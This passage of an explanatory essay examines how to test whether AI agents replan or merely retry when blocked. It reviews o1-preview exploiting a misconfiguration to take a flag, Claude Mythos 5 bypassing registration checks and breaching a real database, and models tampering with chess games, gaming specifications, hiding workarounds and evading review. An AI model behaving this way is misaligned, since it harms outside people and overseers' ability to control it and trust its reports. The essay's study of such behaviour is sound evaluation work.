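| Fixed fallback sequence | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Cue-triggered repertoire | 33.3% | 49.7% | 20.9% |
| Adaptive replanning | 33.3% | 49.7% | 78.8% |

### Where to spend test episodes

The tester in this example used familiar causes in two-thirds of the episodes, which was more than necessary. If all 18 episodes had used novel causes and the agent had picked the fitting repair in 11, roughly the predicted share, the result would have favored replanning over both rivals by about 18 to 1. A few episodes with familiar causes are still worth running to check that the agent can use the tools.

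Some novel obstacles also distinguish the two explanations better than others. The ratio of 3.8 assumes that an agent with a fixed repertoire picks among the three repairs at random. If the obstacle resembles a familiar one closely enough that the repertoire yields the fitting repair half the time, the same four fitting repairs in six give a ratio of only 1.3. If the obstacle looks familiar but the tester has changed a rule so that the standard fix fails, the repertoire explanation predicts the wrong repair and might give the fitting one a probability of only 0.1. Four fitting repairs in six would then favor replanning by 256 to 1. The best episodes are therefore those in which the repertoire explanation makes a definite prediction that differs from what replanning predicts.

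### Agents and devices on a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is a direct precedent for this method. It compares two explanations of how an object moves around a grid containing four colored balloons. The "device" explanation is that the object follows a table that pairs its last move and whatever is in front of it with a next move. The "agent" explanation is that the object heads for one of the balloons and makes errors at some rate. There are 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ different tables. The researchers averaged over all the tables instead of choosing the best one afterward, so the device explanation gained no unfair advantage from its flexibility.

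The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the path's probability under each explanation. Lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
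| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A simple table predicts the path of the object that turns at walls much better than a desire to avoid walls does. The roundabout path to a balloon still favors the agent explanation, so even a path with many wasted moves can be good evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal.

The random path shows a weakness of the method. With equal starting odds, the comparison gives the device explanation a probability of 92%, although neither explanation fits the path well. Random choice, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves, would score 138.6 and beat both, so a tester should include it among the candidates.

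The result also depends on how the tester describes the goal. In another run, the object approached one balloon and then turned toward a different one. An agent explanation that allowed the goal to change scored 30.3, beating the device explanation's 64.5 (lower is better). An agent explanation that assumed a fixed goal scored 92.1 and lost. In a goal-change test, the replanning policy must likewise use the agent's current goal.

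Even when replanning clearly explains the behavior better than stereotyped retries, that doesn't show how the agent chose its actions. Orseau and colleagues point out that the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays well without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is still the simplest description of its play. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a different test, which checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them. But requiring optimal action would exclude most language-model agents, which often make mistakes.

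### Attempts within one run are not independent

The worked example counts each episode as separate evidence, which is reasonable if each comes from a new run. Twelve attempts within one run are much weaker evidence, because the agent's first idea about the cause of the block influences everything it tries later.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how strong this influence can be. The researchers took a record of Claude Mythos 5 acting outside the scope of a security exercise, inserted a reminder of the scope, and let the model continue. When the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three of its own turns came after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

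A rough correction is to divide the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per run and *r* is the correlation between them. If the 12 attempts came from three runs of four attempts each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 12/2.5 = 4.8 independent episodes. The ratio of 71 would fall to about 5.5. The simplest remedy is to score one move per run. The tester can use later moves too, but only if each policy's prediction takes the earlier ones into account.

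### The o1-preview episode

Published incidents usually consist of a single run. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes an early example involving o1-preview, which newer models have long since replaced. The version tested had not received its final safety training. Its task was a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires finding a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.

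A bug kept the target system from starting, so the model could not connect to it. While looking for the cause, the model came across a configuration error that gave it access to part of the test setup. It briefly tried to find out why the target had not started, failed to fix it, and used its new access to get the flag another way.

This run rules out repetition of the same call. It also makes a fixed fallback sequence very unlikely, because the last step relied on access that the model had only just discovered. Both a learned repertoire and replanning remain possible. OpenAI describes the behavior as ordinary system administration and troubleshooting, which a model could have learned as a set of responses to familiar results. OpenAI also sees elements of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to acquire the same things, such as resources. On that reading,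 the model acquired access in order to get the flag. The last step is some evidence for this reading, because it produced the flag without restoring the intended exercise.

The episode is also a selected example. OpenAI gave its models 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges and chose this run as noteworthy. If an agent using stock troubleshooting moves got through in this way once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such run in 1,200 attempts would be about 70%. However, only attempts in which the target was broken should count, and if those were rare, luck is a less likely explanation.

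A rerun could keep the same access but arrange for only a repaired target to reveal the flag, and let the model see this beforehand. A model that replans should concentrate on the repair, while one that repeats a learned trick should use it again even though it no longer works. The task in a second rerun could be only to report whether the target is running, which would make the flag irrelevant.

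OpenAI's later system card for the finished o1 model can't replace these reruns. OpenAI saw no reward hacking (unintended shortcuts to a task's goal) in that model's cybersecurity tests, but it had changed its evaluation methods by then. If the model never met a broken target in those tests, it had less occasion to look for a way around one.

### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 was much longer and did real harm. In a simulated exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model settled on a plan that required publishing harmful software on a public site, but the site's registration checks kept it from opening an account. It spent most of a session of almost 1,900 actions on this problem and eventually got past the checks. Fifteen outside systems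 installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

A short fixed sequence can't explain this run. At one point the model was looking for money to buy something it needed to pass one check, which would help it pass another. Those steps make sense only as means to a later end, so they fit replanning. But a habit of getting whatever the last form or message required would produce the same chain. The attempt that finally worked, which used one more service of a kind the model had already tried many times, was also less inventive than some of the failures.

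Anthropic reran parts of this record with changes, which makes it more informative than the o1-preview episode. In one set of reruns, the researchers added evidence that the outside systems were either real or fake. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with either kind of evidence. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the software. Replanning predicts that the model would keep its goal and change its method in this way. However, the added line changed whether the route was acceptable and left the original obstacle in place.

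Another set of reruns did add a new obstacle, a filter that denies dangerous actions and tells the agent why. Mythos 5 often tried to get around it, but mostly by making simple changes to the same action, which the filter blocked again. That looks more like a varied retry than a new plan. The evidence is thin because Anthropic ran only a few of these tests and the filter was meant to leave no way through.

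The deciding rerun would start before the model's first failed registration, in a sealed simulation, and compare three versions:

| What the tester changes | Repertoire predicts | Replanning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeated attempts to register | Repeated attempts to register |
| Registration has an unfamiliar requirement, with a permitted remedy the model can discover | Familiar ways of registering | Investigation, then the new remedy |
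| A document shows that the target will never install the software | Continued attempts to register | A different plan, or a report that the plan cannot work |

Starting early would reduce the momentum effect, and each version would need many separate runs.

Repeating a scenario without changing the obstacle measures how often a behavior occurs. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the software running the simulation was actively trying to provoke such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. These rates show that the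 original incident was not a one-off, but a stereotyped repertoire could produce them as easily as replanning could.

The model's written reasoning is further evidence, though Anthropic regrets relying on it in its first account of the incidents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

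### When a single run gives the wrong impression

In one run from Anthropic's investigation, the test setup shut down an internal research model's target on schedule. The model went looking for the target and broke into an outsider's system, then recognized the name of a real company and stopped. This run alone suggests that the model gives up a route once it learns whom the route will harm, but the outcome was rare. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It never did so when the company name was obviously fictitious, which indicates that the name mattered.

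Here too, the chance of a later stop depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The same model's persistence could also mislead observers. In another rerun, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, so its long search in the original run depended partly on having no accepted way to stop.

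An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times. A fault in the harness kept the first attempt from working, the run continued, and the model later broke into an outside system. A reader who saw only the break-in might mistake it for determined pursuit of the flag.

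## Reasoning-trained agents compared with earlier chat-trained agents

OpenAI's o1-preview, which found another way to get the flag when its target system failed to start, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before acting. If this training teaches replanning, models without it should respond differently to the same block. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, practice with tools, context length and harness, so a difference in how they respond doesn't show that reasoning training caused it.

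### How the training differs

Developers make a chat model by training a language model to imitate answers written by people, then to produce the kinds of answers people prefer when shown alternatives. Reasoning models go on to large-scale reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and it receives a reward if the answer passes a check, such as a set of software tests. This training makes the reasoning that led to success more likely. Developers can train agents the same way in environments with tools, basing the reward on the final result.

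A chat model may have had little practice at recovering from failed calls. The people who compare its answers in training may also favor a clear explanation of a problem, so it might stop and explain when a call fails. A reasoning model that has practiced with tools should persist longer. It could also compare several repairs before trying one, which would help it replan.

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a fixed habit. Suppose that in training, a proportion *q* of failures clear on the first retry. An agent that checks the cause first always needs two calls, one to check and one to fix the problem. An agent that retries first needs one call if the failure has cleared and three if it hasn't, for an average of

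*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*.

Retrying first takes fewer than two calls on average whenever *q*, the share of training failures that clear on a retry, is above one half. If 80% clear, the average is 1.4 calls. An agent rewarded for short runs would then learn to retry first, and might keep doing so where most blocks are permanent. Reasoning could override this habit, although training also shapes the reasoning.

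The reward also determines which responses improve. For example, Chen and colleagues gave no positive reward for stopping correctly, so their evidence that recovery training works is strongest for retrying and switching tools.

### The chess study

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program so much stronger than any of them that winning by normal play was in effect blocked. According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and recorded whether it tried to win by tampering with the game.

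| Model | Type | Attempts without hints |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 37% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 11% of trials |
| o1, o3-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning | None |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | None |

In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then changed the stored position of the pieces so that its opponent resigned. o1-preview succeeded in 6% of trials, and R1 never did. BGR, a technology news site, reports that o1-preview made an attempt in 52 runs and none in 71, which would make the attempt rate 42% rather than 37%.

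Both models that left normal play were reasoning models, but so were three of the five that didn't. If the behavior were unrelated to reasoning training, there would still be a 48% chance (5/7 × 4/6) that both were reasoning models, so the study is poor evidence that this training made the difference. Palisade's researchers suggest that OpenAI may have tightened its models' guardrails, which could explain why o1 and o3-mini made no attempts. They also caution that developers can change a model during a study without announcing it, and that R1 had less time to think because its service was overloaded.

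In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize the definition of a hack because it included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the chess engine but could simply have been bad moves. They accept the claim of hacking for o3, a later reasoning model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for R1.

The wording of the task can also affect how often agents cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replicated a different chess test that asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when one sentence was changed so that agents had to show their chess ability against other players. An agent asked only to beat an engine may reasonably think that outside help is allowed.

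Palisade's results also don't establish whether o1-preview worked out that changing the board would win or habitually inspected and edited files whenever a task went badly. Testing it against a weaker opponent would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that tampered only when it needed to would then play normally.

### Repetition

Comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning avoids the other differences between model generations. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to learn what each tool did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task. In one condition, called drift, the software reassigned the names of seven tools after each task, so the name of a tool that read files might now belong to one that tested a network connection.

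Claude Sonnet 5 repeated fewer calls and completed more episodes when it reasoned more. At low effort, it made an average of 164 calls per episode to names it had already tried, compared with 134 at medium effort and 132 at high. It ran out of actions in eight episodes at low effort, one at medium and none at high. Some repetition was necessary because the names kept changing.

In another condition, each valid call had a 15% chance of timing out, so an immediate retry would usually work. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of timeouts, GPT-5.4 after 47.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash after 12.9% and GPT-OSS 20B after none. All four are reasoning models, so reasoning training doesn't make agents retry at similar rates.

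### Diagnosis

Kraishan compared three pairs of models on the same tasks with the same injected faults. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on and off. The others were DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the reasoning and chat versions of Qwen3. The table shows the reasoning model's result minus the chat model's (or, for Claude, minus its result with reasoning off), in percentage points:

| Family | Treated the result as a problem | Changed the next action | Reached the fault-free end state |
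|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All three | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Across all 450 matched pairs of runs, the first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not. The Qwen models account for much of the effect, and the results for Claude and DeepSeek are less certain on their own.

The reasoning models may not have noticed fewer problems. Kraishan judged noticing by what an agent wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) makes this plausible. With reasoning turned on, much less of an agent's visible text interpreted tool results, apparently because the agent did that work in its reasoning. Higher effort could also shift the reasoning toward retrieving information, checking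 it and recovering from errors, but the pattern depended heavily on the task.

More reasoning can also make a failure harder to diagnose. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, found that most models did better with reasoning on, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one example, Opus's first query failed. It adjusted the query and found the answer with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it changed several settings in each new attempt and never found a combination that worked. Changing several settings at once makes it hard to tell which one caused the failure.

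Results on ordinary test questions are also mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models made more logical errors than chat models on one broad exam but recovered from them much more often. Chat models did better on a test of logical reading. These tests involved no blocked actions, so they provide little evidence about how agents diagnose obstacles.

### Finding a substitute

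The reasoning models in Kraishan's study changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. ScrambleToolBench is a better test of whether an agent can work out where a missing tool has gone. The seven reassigned names form a cycle, in which each tool takes the name of the next. Here is a shorter cycle of three:

| Name | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads files | Tests a connection |
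| B | Lists users | Reads files |
| C | Tests a connection | Lists users |

An agent that needs to read a file calls A and finds that it now tests a connection. The connection test used to be at C, so the agent calls C, which now lists users. The user-listing tool used to be at B, so the agent calls B, which reads the file. The agent only needs to know where each tool used to be, not the length of the cycle.

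With seven tools in the cycle, tracing takes six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one has moved is about 71%, so tracing should add an average of 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls per task. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 38 extra calls at low effort, 31 at medium and 32 at high. Comparing these figures exaggerates the agent's inefficiency, because the 4.25 estimate assumes that it identified every tool during the first task, which it never did.

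A second measure compares Sonnet with random choice among the names it had already identified. After seeing that a name had changed, Sonnet called the next name in the chain within three actions in 14.0% of cases at low effort, 11.9% at medium and 14.1% at high. Random choice would have done so in 10.6%. More reasoning made the search less wasteful but did not make Sonnet more likely to use what it knew about the old names. This is fairly direct evidence that better recovery can come from better searching rather than from a plan that fits the obstacle.

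### Stopping

The effect of reasoning on stopping depends on the model. Under drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort. It quit before reaching the action limit in all 18 of its low-effort failures, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 failed eight times at low effort but never quit early. Extra reasoning therefore kept Gemini from quitting too soon and helped Sonnet finish within the limit.

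Reasoning can also lead an agent to stop without trying. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly reasoned that it could not access an online document, then gave a disclaimer without running a search. With reasoning off, agents sometimes avoided such mistakes by calling the tool.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, for specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something the user or developer didn't intend. In one of the eight settings, the task was impossible because the agent had to summarize an article but the instructions file was empty. The agent could report the problem or invent a summary that would pass an automatic check.

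All four models gamed their tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The three coding settings, which include the empty file, were all impossible to complete as intended. The rate rose by an average of 301%, or about fourfold, in those settings, compared with 43% in the other five. The coding tasks also most resembled the models' training, so the models may have carried over a habit of producing something that passes. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on the more complex tasks and so had fewer chances to game them.

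In the empty-file task, newer models invented answers far less often when they were told to skip any item they couldn't solve. With that instruction, no model invented an answer in more than 7% of its runs. The option to give up helped less in the other two impossible settings, which involved a faulty software test.

### Persistence in system cards

Developers also report how their newest models behave when a task becomes difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far by nearly every measure, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable. In one case, the model tried to cover up a workaround for missing permissions.

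Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. In one example, it tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall behavior as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's but better than that of most earlier Claude models, so its newer models have not behaved steadily worse as they became more capable.

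These cases show that current models sometimes get around obstacles in ways their users wouldn't want, but they don't show that reasoning caused this. In one CheatBench run, for example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein by itself as a test of its ability. After a checking tool rejected seven designs, the agent found where a colleague's work was stored. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not look at that work, then opened the file with its next command. An agent's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do next.

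### Does reasoning training cause the difference?

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early study of software agents, scored 19 models from 0 to 10 on how far they relied on their own reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. This difference between the groups can mislead, because QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and Qwen2.5-32B, the chat model it was built from, scored 2.31. DeepSeek R1 and V3 also had similar scores. At low effort, o1 relied on its own reasoning slightly more than at high effort, so more reasoning did not mean less attention to feedback.

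The harness mattered more than the difference between the groups. When o1 could use its built-in format for tool calls, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. A low score isn't evidence of replanning, because the scoring guide's example of a perfect 0 includes an agent that keeps retrying similar settings, as long as it waits for each result.

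Results from newer models also suggest that reasoning training alone does not explain how an agent behaves. In CheatBench, overall cheating rates for nine recent agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less even when they found an opportunity. Those two are also reasoning models, so something else must explain the difference.

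The comparisons that come closest to isolating reasoning answer different questions:

| What changes | Main results | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, same model | Fewer failed searches in ScrambleToolBench, but no better use of the chain | Only two models, both already trained to reason |
| Reasoning on or off, same model | Most models improve in CCTU; no clear change in recovery for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training |
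| Reasoning training, same starting model | More specification gaming in all four pairs | Ability also improves, and the tasks don't measure recovery from a block |

Training seems to affect specification gaming more than the amount of reasoning does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at different levels of reasoning effort. All six gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. This fits the idea that training leaves habits that don't depend on long reasoning, though it is indirect evidence about retries.

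For replanning itself, the evidence is thin and mixed. None of these studies ran an obstacle swap on a model before and after reasoning training. Such a test would need four conditions, with reasoning on and off in both versions of the model. The tester would prompt the earlier version to think step by step in the "on" condition and use the same harness throughout. In an invented example, the first repair fits the cause in these proportions of runs:

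| Version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 75% |

Here, training has made the agent's immediate response less suited to the obstacle, as a stronger habit would. It has also raised the benefit of reasoning from 10 points to 45. Comparing only the two "on" conditions would show the improvement but not the habit. The earlier version must already know how to use the tools, which rules out some open models, such as the OLMo 3 pair that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested.
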